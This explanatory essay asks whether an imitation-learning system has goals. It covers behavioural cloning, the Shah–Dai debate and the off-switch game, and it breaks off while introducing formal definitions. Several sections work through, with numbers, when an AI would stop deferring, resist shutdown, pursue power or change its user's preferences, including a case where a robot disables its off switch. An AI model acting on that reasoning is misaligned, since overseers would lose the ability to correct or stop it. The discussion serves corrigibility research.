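# Imitation learning and whether an imitating agent is goal-directed

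## What imitation learning is and what it means to have a goal

Imitation learning is a family of methods in which engineers record what a person (or sometimes another machine) does in many situations, then train a system to do the same. Self-driving research has used it since the 1980s, and large language models also start out this way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. The people being copied usually have goals. Researchers disagree about whether a system that copies them has the same goals, different goals, or none. The answer matters because much of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous assumes that the AI has goals.

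A commuter drives to the same office every weekday. Engineers mount a camera on her dashboard, record a year of her steering, braking and accelerating, and train a network to predict her next action from each camera image. One morning they let the network drive, and the car arrives at the office. Was the network trying to get to the office?

Suppose a program is trained to imitate a commuter using a year of recordings of her drive to work. The commuter has a goal in any ordinary sense of the word, because she finds another route if the bridge closes and drives across town if her employer moves there. The program received images and pedal positions, and nobody told it that there was an office. On an uneventful morning the two drive identically, so the drive can't show whether the program has a goal too. Closing the bridge would be more informative, but if the recordings include a few closures,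 the program may have learned to turn round at a barrier in the same way as it learned to stop at a red light.

### Copying actions

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation (or "state") $s$, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The commuter is the *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behaviour the system copies, and the program is the *imitator*. Most of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert". In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, where the learner's task is to approximate the policy behind their behaviour.

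The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, treats this as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as input and the recorded action as the right answer. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon driving project, among the method's earliest successes. ALVINN's network had a single hidden layer of five units and turned a 30-by-32 image into one of a fixed set of driving actions.

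Training adjusts the policy so that the recorded actions become probable. For $N$ recorded pairs of situation and action, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which is minus the average log-probability that the imitator gave to what the demonstrator actually did. Suppose the log holds three moments. The commuter turned right at a junction, and the program had given that action probability 0.8. She went straight on at the next one, which the program had at 0.5. Then she braked for a cyclist, which it had at only 0.1. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Most of it comes from the cyclist, so that is where training pushes hardest. If the program later gives braking a probability of 0.4, that term falls to 0.92 and the average to 0.61.

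*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the imitator's. The imitator with the best score chooses each action with the same probability as the demonstrator. If she takes the river road three mornings in four, and nothing the imitator can observe explains the choice, the ideal imitator takes it with probability 0.75, even if the river road is always quicker. If she misses her exit once a month, the imitator does too, on average. The formula contains no term for the office, the time of arrival or anything else that happens after the action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that people are often confused about how a mimic could outdo its expert, and answer that it is generally not designed to.

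(That is a fact about the loss. A network might still need something like a destination inside it in order to get the loss very low, and whether it would is a large part of the dispute.)

Recordings also leave out some of what determines the expert's actions. If the commuter were instead a driver who goes somewhere different every day, the camera image at an intersection would no longer determine what she does. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the expert's action as $a = E(o, h)$, where $o$ is the observation and $h$ is the driver's internal state, including the intended destination. A plain imitator gets only $o$. Even if it learned to make turns and avoid collisions, they argue, it would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections". ALVINN's creator, Dean Pomerleau, had already noticed that at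 a fork his network could output two very different directions and swing between them.

To fix this, they also recorded the driver's intention as a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", and fed it to the network during training. After training, a passenger or a navigation program gives the commands. Adding the command to the inputs did not guarantee that it would affect the network's output, so they also built a version in which the command switches between separate branches of the network. They tested the approach in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale truck. The resulting vehicle goes where someone wants to go, although its network does no route planning.

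### What else a demonstrator can supply

A cloned policy is fragile because small errors can compound. If it steers slightly wrong, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the commuter ever drove, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there. The policy's next action is more or less a guess, which can take the car further off course. A gap between the situations in training and those met later is called *distribution shift*. To counter it, Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the driver's steering signal while recording, so that the car drifted and the driver had to recover. They then trained the policy on the recovery alone.

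In *online imitation*, the imitator gets further data from the demonstrator after the initial demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard method, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The partly trained imitator acts, the demonstrator corrects it by labeling the situations it reached with what she would have done there, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. They tested the method on steering in a racing game, with a human expert as demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program. DAgger uses the demonstrator only during training, so it produces a *frozen imitator*. An *online imitator* in the full sense continues to watch or ask the demonstrator while it acts.

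*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward from the demonstrator's behaviour. The reward scores situations and actions so that the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to score highly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from how the expert acts to why. The system then pursues the inferred reward, through a planner or further training, possibly by roads the commuter never took. Burnwal and colleagues call the inference problem ill-defined, partly because many reward functions can explain one optimal policy. For example, a year of commuting is consistent with wanting to be at the desk by nine, and also with wanting a particular parking space. Such a system is the least controversial example of a goal-pursuing copy, though its goal may not be the commuter's.

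*Adversarial imitation* trains two networks against each other. A classifier estimates the probability $c(s,a)$ that a given pair of situation and action came from the demonstrator rather than the imitator, and the imitator's reward is $\log c(s,a) - \log(1 - c(s,a))$. If the classifier is perfect and a pair turns up three times as often in the commuter's driving as in the program's, then $c$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.10. A pair that is equally common in both earns zero. The method trains the program to be indistinguishable from the commuter, both in which situations the car gets into and in what the driver does in them. It uses a reward, but the reward is for resembling the commuter, and it is zero for every pair once the resemblance is complete.

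Plain *reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no demonstrator. The designers choose a reward, say a bonus for reaching the office minus a little for every minute on the road, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here consequences do the selecting. A shortcut that the commuter never used improves the RL score and worsens the cloning loss. RL pays for this with a great deal of trial and error, often thousands or millions of steps, and so engineers like to combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a policy that its builders had trained on human play, as Osa and colleagues recount.

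### Text as behaviour

The basic training of a language model, next-token prediction, is a special case of behavioural cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) spell out the correspondence in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation that follows is the old text with the new token added. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the tokens that came next. The cloning loss is the negative average of the same log-probabilities, so maximising the sum minimises the loss. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "she drove to work", and the model gives "work" a probability of 0.1 after "she drove to". That word then adds a term of 2.30 to the loss before averaging, the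 same as in the cyclist example.

The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* applies this to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It describes prompting GPT-3 to behave like an agent as a scaled-up version of cloning, with all the demonstration-like text in the training data in place of recordings of one task. Like the driver with a hidden destination, writers know things that are not on the page. A model that copies them faithfully has to guess the missing facts, but it states its guesses as confidently as the writers stated what they knew. The essay attributes some of GPT-3's fabrications to this.

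All of this describes a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text. The assistants people use have also gone through *post-training*, which trains them on more examples and with RL, so they are no longer pure imitators.

### What would count as a goal

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) thought that systems that search over possible actions and pick whichever scores best on some measure are usually goal-directed, but that having a goal can't be defined as doing this kind of search. That definition, though an obvious one, would exclude many humans, who pursue goals without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions. It would also include a program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which has no meaningful goal.

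Shah's main example compares two noughts-and-crosses players. One runs minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move for every position in a table. The two play identically, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly while the table player loses easily. Based on this example, Shah roughly defines an agent as goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. He admits that he has no theory of which goals should count, although "human well-being" should and "follow this exact table" shouldn't.

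By that criterion, the driving program has the goal of reaching the office only if asking what would get the car there predicts what the program does when the bridge closes or the firm moves. It could easily meet the criterion only in part, finding its way around closures but still driving to the old building after the firm moves. Shah also raises the possibility that people sometimes attribute goals to a system, saying "it wants to win," because they have no better model of it. Someone who knows how the driving program was trained might predict its behavior at a closed bridge more accurately from what the commuter used to do at similar-looking barriers.

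It is tempting to replace all this fuzziness with mathematics and say that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function, a function that gives numbers to possible courses of events. Shah rejected this, because every behaviour passes. The recipe is short. Take any policy that picks a definite action after each history $h$ of events so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy picks } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

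Over a run of fixed length, the policy gets the maximum $U$ at every step, so it maximises total $U$. This is true of the minimax player, the table, and Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. A useful notion of a goal therefore has to be narrower than "maximises something".

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Coherence theorems say, roughly, that an agent whose choices do not fit the maximising of expected utility is liable to adopt a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed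 behavior*, argues against Shah that considerations of this kind do push advanced AI towards having goals. She uses "goal-directed" to mean that a system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Shah's narrow point still holds, since the fact that a utility function fits a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system favours any outcomes. Something else has to make it favour them. RL is an obvious candidate because its reward depends on what happens. The cloning loss measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, so if a cloned policy does come to favour certain outcomes, the reason must lie in the demonstrator or in how the network learns to imitate her.

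### Why the risk argument needs goals

An *instrumental subgoal* is something useful for almost any goal. The standard example is staying switched on, summed up in the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Shah adds power, resources and improvements to the system's own algorithms, and he treats the pursuit of these as a consequence of goal-directedness, not as its definition. These subgoals are central to what he calls the Misspecified Goal argument, which holds that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and, if the goals are even slightly wrong, will end up working against people. *There are no coherence theorems* reports that writers who rely on coherence theorems commonly make the same predictions, namely that the agents will want power and resources and will resist shutdown.

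The predictions depend on the agent having the goal. The twitching robot also has a utility function, by the recipe above, but that function doesn't imply that it will guard its power cable. If the robot breaks down on Tuesday, we can always write a utility function that ranks breaking down on Tuesday highest. Shah concludes that intelligence alone isn't enough for the argument to work, since an intelligent agent that never accumulates power is possible in principle.

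Imitators make this harder to judge, because their demonstrators have instrumental subgoals of their own. The commuter fills the tank and wouldn't hand her keys to a stranger. A program that imitates her well also stops for petrol. It may stop because it needs fuel to arrive, or only because a low gauge came before a petrol station in the recordings. We could test this by converting the car to electric power, letting the program see the change, and leaving the old fuel gauge on empty. A program that stops in order to arrive would look for a charger, while one that stops because of the gauge would still go to the pump. So sensible, self-preserving behaviour is weak evidence that an imitator has a goal. How it behaves in situations the demonstrator never faced is much stronger evidence.

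"Is the imitator goal-directed?" therefore runs together three questions that need separate evidence. Does it *act* as if it had a goal? That concerns behaviour, above all behaviour in new situations, and experimenters can investigate it by closing bridges; several formal measures try to put a number on it. Does it *contain* a goal, in the sense that something inside the network represents an outcome and steers the choice of actions towards it? The two noughts-and-crosses players are a warning here, since no ordinary game tells them apart. (A part of a network that itself searches for actions serving some objective is an *inner optimiser*.)

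The third question is whose goal it is. The car that Codevilla and colleagues built heads for its passenger's destination. In a note added to his post, Shah held that an agent that shows goal-directed behaviour only because it is looking at some other agent is not itself goal-directed. A reader objected that doing what another agent likes is also a goal. Shah broadly agreed and stopped calling such agents "not goal-directed", though he still thought the distinction important. The three questions can easily have different answers for the same agent. A big enough table of the commuter's responses would drive as if it wanted to reach the office, but it would contain no goal, and only the commuter would ever have wanted to get to work.

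## Whether a goal taken from someone else counts as one's own

If a program drives to the office only because a commuter used to, it's natural to say that the goal is hers and the program only copies her driving. Rohin Shah took roughly this view of imitation in general. In a later post of the series that began with his noughts-and-crosses players, he gave imitation learning as a way to build an agent that is not goal-directed, one that acts much as some other agent does but has no goal of its own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about AI safety, was not convinced, and the two debated it in the comments.

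Dai supposes that the demonstrator is goal-directed. If a bridge closes in a way that no recording covers, her next move depends on where she is going and which roads lead there. Dai couldn't see how an imitator could get that move right without performing the same sort of computation she does. If the imitator can't cope with new situations, he thought, it is more like a tool than an agent. On this argument, an imitator good enough to count as an agent has a goal.

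This argument applies to imitators that succeed, and doesn't show that training produces one. "I don't see how else" also doesn't rule out simpler methods. The program might get around many unfamiliar closures by following yellow detour signs, with no idea of a destination. But signs won't help in every situation, and the wider the range of new situations an imitator handles as the demonstrator would, the harder it is to explain its success without something inside it that plays the part of the office.

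The argument has another gap, because an agent can work out what a planner would do without sharing her goal. A detective who predicts a burglar's next move has to plan the burglary in his head, but he does not want to steal anything. He uses the prediction for something else, such as catching the burglar. An imitator instead does what it predicts the planner would do. If nothing else in the system can overrule that prediction, there is very little difference between predicting a planner and being one, at least for the people affected by the imitator's actions.

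Shah conceded that a copy of a human is goal-directed only to the extent that humans are, and thought this alone showed that agents can be less than fully goal-directed. That is a modest claim, since humans are goal-directed enough to cause trouble. He also had another reason for his view, which doesn't depend on how goal-directed humans are.

### The switching case

Suppose Rohin Shah is pursuing goal X, so his AI assistant pursues X too. If he switches to goal Y, the assistant also switches because it is aligned with him. Shah feels it is wrong to say that the assistant was ever really directed at X. He describes it as directed at "whatever goal Rohin has", which seems to him distinctly less goal-directed.

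He is right about X. An agent that cared about X for its own sake would have had a reason to carry on and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because X is more likely to come about if the agent keeps pursuing it. Hudson (2025) makes the same observation about most goals in *Corrigibility Transformation*. He calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. X gives Shah's assistant no such incentive.

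The assistant can still have a goal even though it switches tasks when Shah wants something different. The commuter also changes her destination when her firm moves across town. Her goal was to get to work all along, and we described it badly if we said it was to reach a particular address. By the same reasoning, the assistant has one constant goal, which is to bring about what Shah wants. If one way of doing that fails, it looks for another, so it fits Shah's own rough definition of a goal-directed agent.

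Shah suspected that he had the wrong word. He wrote that he might have meant an agent that pursues the standard instrumental subgoals, or one whose goal is not defined in terms of someone else's. An assistant with the fixed aim that Shah should get whatever he currently wants would fit the first description but not the second, because its goal is defined entirely in terms of his. It would still have reason to pursue the usual subgoals, since it can't help him if it is broken, it can help him more if it has money, and a rival assistant might get in its way. It could even do well by changing what Shah wants to something easier to provide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, mentions that an AI might have an incentive to change its user's preferences, but sets the possibility aside.

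So an agent with a borrowed goal certainly lacks one instrumental subgoal, which is to keep the goal's content the same when the person it came from changes their mind. Shah needs a further argument to rule out the other instrumental subgoals, and the one he gives depends on what he means by "the agent".

### Frozen and online imitators

Another commenter asked Shah what makes the assistant switch goals, and whether "the agent" meant the trained network alone or the network together with a training process that is still taking in demonstrations. The commenter expected that an imitator trained while Shah pursued X would keep pursuing X after Shah had moved to Y. Shah replied that he had been imagining the whole learning system, and that the commenter's analysis seemed right.

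Suppose the engineers train the imitator on the commuter's recordings until Friday and then freeze the network. Over the weekend, her firm moves to a new building. On Monday she drives there, while the imitator, if it generalises from its old data in the obvious way, drives to the old building. If a borrowed goal is one that changes when its owner's goal changes, then the imitator's goal, if it has one, is no longer borrowed, and nobody else shares it.

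The commenter allowed for an exception: the imitator might also have learned to copy whatever process leads the demonstrator to change her goals. If the recordings cover several jobs and include the letters that told her where to report, a frozen program that receives a new letter might switch jobs too. It would then be copying a higher-level goal, such as keeping her job, and switching for the same reason she does, so it looks about as goal-directed as she is.

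The switching case requires a path by which the person's present wishes reach the system's choice of actions, so whether the weights are frozen isn't quite the right test, either. Continued learning is one such path and a command input is another. The car that Codevilla and colleagues built learned nothing after its training, but it still turned wherever its passenger told it to, because the command was one of its inputs. Even an imitator that retrains every night has frozen weights during the day.

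Suppose that by Tuesday the imitator really does have the goal of reaching the old building, and that it can foresee the nightly retraining. As Hudson points out, a partly learned goal will often give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates. Shah's assistant follows him from X to Y only if each version along the way allows the next update, which Shah assumes in his example. A program that only predicts the next press of the pedal has no incentive to avoid updates. Whether training can turn such a program into one that pursues a goal is the question about inner optimisers, and the switching case doesn't answer it.

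One difference between copying a person and adopting her goal remains after freezing. Another participant in the thread observed that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving her own objectives, whereas a more capable imitator is only supposed to get better at imitating the person as she was. A network ten times the size, trained on the commuter's recordings, should reproduce her driving more accurately, including missing her exit once a month. An AI that had adopted her goal would use the extra capability to arrive earlier. In this sense the imitator is less goal-directed than the human it copies.

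The weakness in this argument is the phrase "supposed to", which describes the target of training, not what a real network does in situations the recordings don't cover. The argument also limits the imitator only to the demonstrator's level of ambition, which may be high, and a perfect copy of a ruthless executive would be just as ruthless.

The commenter who had asked about "the agent" then asked whether the version that keeps learning would be basically as goal-directed as the human. Shah thought it would not, except perhaps if the copy were perfect. He argued that in practice the imitator will be unsure what the human is going to do, and that a system that has this uncertainty and gets its goals from a human doesn't adopt all the instrumental subgoals. He cited a small mathematical model of an AI with an off switch as support.

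### What deferring is worth

The model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It is one of a family of models called *assistance games*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to maximise a human's utility without being sure what that utility is. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human is still present, and her next move gives the AI more evidence about her utility.

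In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action that would be worth $U$ to a human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once for a payoff of $U$, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

If the robot doesn't consult her, the best it can expect is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, because it will act if the action looks good on average and otherwise shut down. Now suppose it waits, and suppose she is rational, so that she allows the action when $U \ge 0$ and presses the switch when $U < 0$. The payoff is then $U$ in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is $\max(U, 0)$. The gain from deferring is therefore

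$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

This can't be negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, so its average is never less than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to $U > 0$ and some to $U < 0$. Deferring avoids the possible losses from acting and keeps the possible gains that shutting down would give up.

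Suppose $U$ is $+2$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Acting is worth $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Deferring is worth $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, because the human blocks the action when $U$ is $-1$. The gain from deferring is therefore 0.5. If the robot knows that $U$ is $+2$, acting and deferring are both worth 2, so the gain is zero. More generally, if the robot assigns probability $p$ to $+2$, the gain is $2p - (3p - 1) = 1 - p$. This holds when $p$ is at least one third, which makes acting at least as good as shutting down.

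If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is right, deferring is worth $2p(1-e) - (1-p)e$, and the gain from deferring falls to $(1-p) - (1+p)e$. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which this gain is zero.

| Robot's probability that $U = +2$ | Acting | Deferring to a rational human | Gain | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
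| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human's use of it carries information about $U$, so nobody had to program the robot to respect off switches. This reason wouldn't apply to a switch that lightning might trip. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only 0.25 in the even-odds case, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also contrast a switch used by a human with one tripped at random.

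This is good support for part of Shah's claim, since staying switched on isn't a subgoal for an agent in this position. But the robot in the model is fully an expected utility maximiser whose goal is someone else's welfare. The theorem therefore describes a goal-directed agent that lacks one subgoal, and Shah was right to doubt the word.

### How the incentive runs out

The theorem needs a human who knows what is good for her and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They work out the trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $g(U)$ for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $g'(U)$ for its slope, and $C$ for the event that she overrules the robot's best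 guess. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if its supervisor overruled it at random. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply her decision responds to what is at stake. When the robot is confident and the supervisor is erratic, the difference is negative, and the robot either acts or switches itself off without asking her.

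Even when a human is perfectly rational, a robot that can mishear her may do better to act without asking. Neth discusses an assistant, Rob, that might book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from $-40$ to $60$, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that the booking would be good for her and thinks the range is $-10$ to $90$, the figures are 40 and 40.5. With this second range, asking becomes worse than booking if noise flips Alice's yes or no more than about 1.2% of the time.

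Neth also questions whether AI systems would value information. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some respectable decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one of them can prefer not to ask because the evidence might be misleading. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds two more assumptions, that the game happens only once and that giving feedback is no burden on the human. In the table, the gain from asking at 90% confidence is 0.1, so a question isn't worth asking if the human's time and annoyance amount to a loss of 0.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) reduces the robot's decision to how confident it is that it will choose correctly and how confident it is that the human will.

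A deeper objection concerns the bottom row. Every answer the human gives teaches the robot something, and once it has learned all it can, it has nothing to gain by deferring. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research group of Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Making some of the robot's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because the robot averages over it and acts on $\mathbb{E}[U]$ as it would on a fixed goal.

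A robot that is still uncertain about $U$ may also prefer to stay on if it expects that it could learn $U$ by some other means and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as a limitation, since the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. In the even-odds case, suppose the robot can disable the switch and find out $U$, but doing so lowers its payoff by $c$. Its expected payoff is then $1 - c$, compared with $1 - 1.5e$ for deferring to a human who errs at rate $e$. So the robot disables the switch whenever $c < 1.5e$, even though it is still completely unsure whether the action is good.

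Defenders of assistance games can fairly answer that we lose nothing when a robot that has learned what the human wants stops deferring, since overriding a mistaken press of the off switch helps her. But this answer doesn't cover a robot that is confident and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which errors in the robot's reward model, such as a programmer might make, remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has good reason to listen when people talk about blue and green, but nothing they do can persuade it that they don't want paperclips, because its prior assigns that possibility zero probability.

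The dispute therefore depends on whether designers can specify a set of hypotheses that contains the truth and a learning rule that finds it. If they can, the AI has to defer only while it is learning, but if they can't, it stops deferring in just the cases where people would want to stop it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid the problem by making deference a separate part of the AI's utility, with strict priority over the task, so that deference no longer depends on the AI's uncertainty. Designers could also keep the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful as well as easier to correct.

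### Which imitators have this kind of doubt

Shah returned to the classification in the comments on another post. Steven Byrnes, a fellow researcher, had remarked that assistance games still seem to describe a goal-seeking system, whose goal is that the human gets what she wants. In reply, Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, divided AI systems into three kinds:

- an agent that optimises a known, definite utility function, which he called clearly goal-directed;
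- an agent that optimises a utility function it is uncertain about and gets information about from humans, which he called unclear;
- a system that isn't maximising any simple utility function at all, which he called not goal-directed.

He classed assistance games as unclear cases of goal-directedness, because a goal drives the AI's actions but comes from another agent, and he said imitation learning is unclear for the same reason. This is a retreat from the post Dai had criticised, which used an imitator as a clear example of an agent without a goal.

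Byrnes wasn't sure that the middle class differs in kind from the first. An AI that serves a human has to observe her to learn what she likes, just as an AI that maximises the speed of a racing car has to observe the car to learn how it responds to different fuels. The two didn't seem very different to him at a fundamental level, but he thought the practical difference was very important, because the AI that serves the human doesn't seem to have the troublesome subgoals. Shah basically agreed. The comparison also shows that the good behaviour depends on the AI expecting the human to correct it, which gives it a reason to leave the decision to her. It has no such reason to defer to a racing car.

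Many imitators don't belong in the middle class, because they lack the doubt that defines it. The frozen clone that gives the river road a probability of 0.75 draws an action with those odds and drives. It doesn't weigh asking the driver it copies against acting, and her answer would change nothing unless answers were among its inputs. If it defers to anyone, it is copying her, as it is when it pulls over for a police car. A frozen clone therefore has either no goal or a fixed one acquired in training, and the off-switch theorem covers neither case.

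An imitator that can ask is closer to the robot in the game. Suppose its best guess about her next action has probability $q$ of being right. A free question raises its chance of matching her from $q$ to 1, so the gain is $1 - q$, which has the same form as before and also tends to vanish as the imitator learns. Shah's example was a resource that the imitator has never seen. If the imitator is confident enough that the human would acquire the resource, it does so too. Otherwise, it might look for more evidence of what she would do. Shah said that this assumes a method of imitation learning that allows for such uncertainty. With the methods in use when he wrote, he said, the system would extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody could have it.

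Even an imitator that asks is unsure what the human would *do*, whereas the robot in the game is unsure what is *good* for her. This difference matters for the off switch, because a human demonstrator doesn't have one and would resist the nearest equivalent. Shah accepted that an imitator takes on the subgoals it has seen and acquires resources as the human does; he claimed only that it adds no extra subgoals for itself. So when someone reaches for the switch, a good deal depends on how the designers set up the imitation. The system stops if it treats the gesture as a correction, meaning that the right action is to stop, but it may well resist if it works out what the demonstrator would do in its place.

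### Borrowed purposes in philosophy

Philosophers have an older dispute about purposes that come from someone else. It concerns *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather or a desire is about lunch. John Searle held that minds have original, or intrinsic, intentionality, while words and maps have only derived intentionality. The mark on a map stands for the commuter's office only because people made the map and use it that way. Searle also set apart a merely figurative kind, as when we say that water running downhill is trying to reach the sea. On his view, a computer program doesn't acquire original intentionality just by running, however well it performs. The driving program's "goal" would then be derived, like the meaning of the mark on the map, or perhaps only figurative, like the water's.

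Daniel Dennett replied that human purposes are derived too. In his best-known example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen, and you build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and keep out of danger for four hundred years. You can't foresee what it will meet, so you have to let it form plans of its own. By Searle's standard its purposes are derived from yours, however ingenious it becomes. But people, Dennett argued, borrowing from Richard Dawkins, are themselves survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of genes. If derived purposes aren't real purposes, then ours aren't either, and if ours are real, being derived is no disqualification. (Dennett's own test for a purpose was whether assuming one lets us predict behaviour, which is close to Shah's.)

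One can resist this by denying that natural selection has purposes to pass on, in which case human purposes may be the first in the chain. People would then have original intentionality, but that would do little to show that an imitator's goal isn't its own. Two driving programs could be identical in every weight, even if one was trained on the commuter's recordings and the other by trial and error. They would take the same roads and resist the same interruptions. If only one of them has a goal of its own, then owning the goal makes no difference to anything the car does, so ownership can't be what the argument about AI risk is concerned with.

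Dennett's story is relevant to the switching case because derived purposes can drift. The robot that sets out to protect you may, over four centuries, take up projects that do you no good. Similarly, people use contraception even though it tends to limit the spread of their genes. In both cases the goal came from somewhere else, and nothing keeps it in line with its source. Shah's assistant is unusual because its goal changes when the person's does. Where a goal came from is a separate fact from what it depends on now, and only the second lets us predict what happens when the person changes her mind.

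Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their robot to an employee and the human to a company, but note that the robot has no interests of its own. Economists usually assume that an employee does, and that wages have to align her interests with the company's. Any misalignment in the robot arises because nobody can specify a reward that is right in every situation, much as no contract can cover every contingency.

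A supermarket buyer spends the spring securing strawberries because her employer wants them. When frost ruins one grower's crop, she finds another grower. In the autumn her employer loses interest in strawberries, and so does she. She still seems to have had a goal in the spring. She took it from her employer, but she pursued it with her own intelligence and for her own reasons, such as pay and pride. Shah's assistant resembles her, except that designers hope it has no such underlying reasons of its own.

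Suppose a man takes a job as warden of a nature reserve because he needs the money, and after ten years he cares about the birds. When the owner decides to sell to a developer, the warden chains himself to the gate. His aim came entirely from the owner, but it now conflicts with the owner's plans. If a frozen imitator has a goal at all, it can end up in the same position without its goal changing, when the person it copied comes to want something else.

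## What formal definitions say about an imitator

Whether a frozen imitator has a fixed goal or none depends partly on what counts as having a goal. Under Shah's rough definition, an agent is goal-directed if some goal predicts what it does in new circumstances. This leaves open which goals to try, how good the prediction must be, and which circumstances count as new. Other researchers have proposed more exact definitions that settle these points in different ways, and some of these definitions classify the same imitator differently.

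### Predicting the imitator from a goal

Dennett's test for whether something has a purpose is whether assuming one helps to predict its behaviour. This test is part of what he called the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent that has beliefs about its situation and acts on its desires. The *physical stance* instead predicts it from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Dennett's test does not depend on how a thing works inside or where its behaviour came from. So by this test, if the commuter wants to reach the office, a program that drives as she does also wants to reach it, at least in situations where it drives like her.

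Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

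where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, gave to the recorded actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device explanations.

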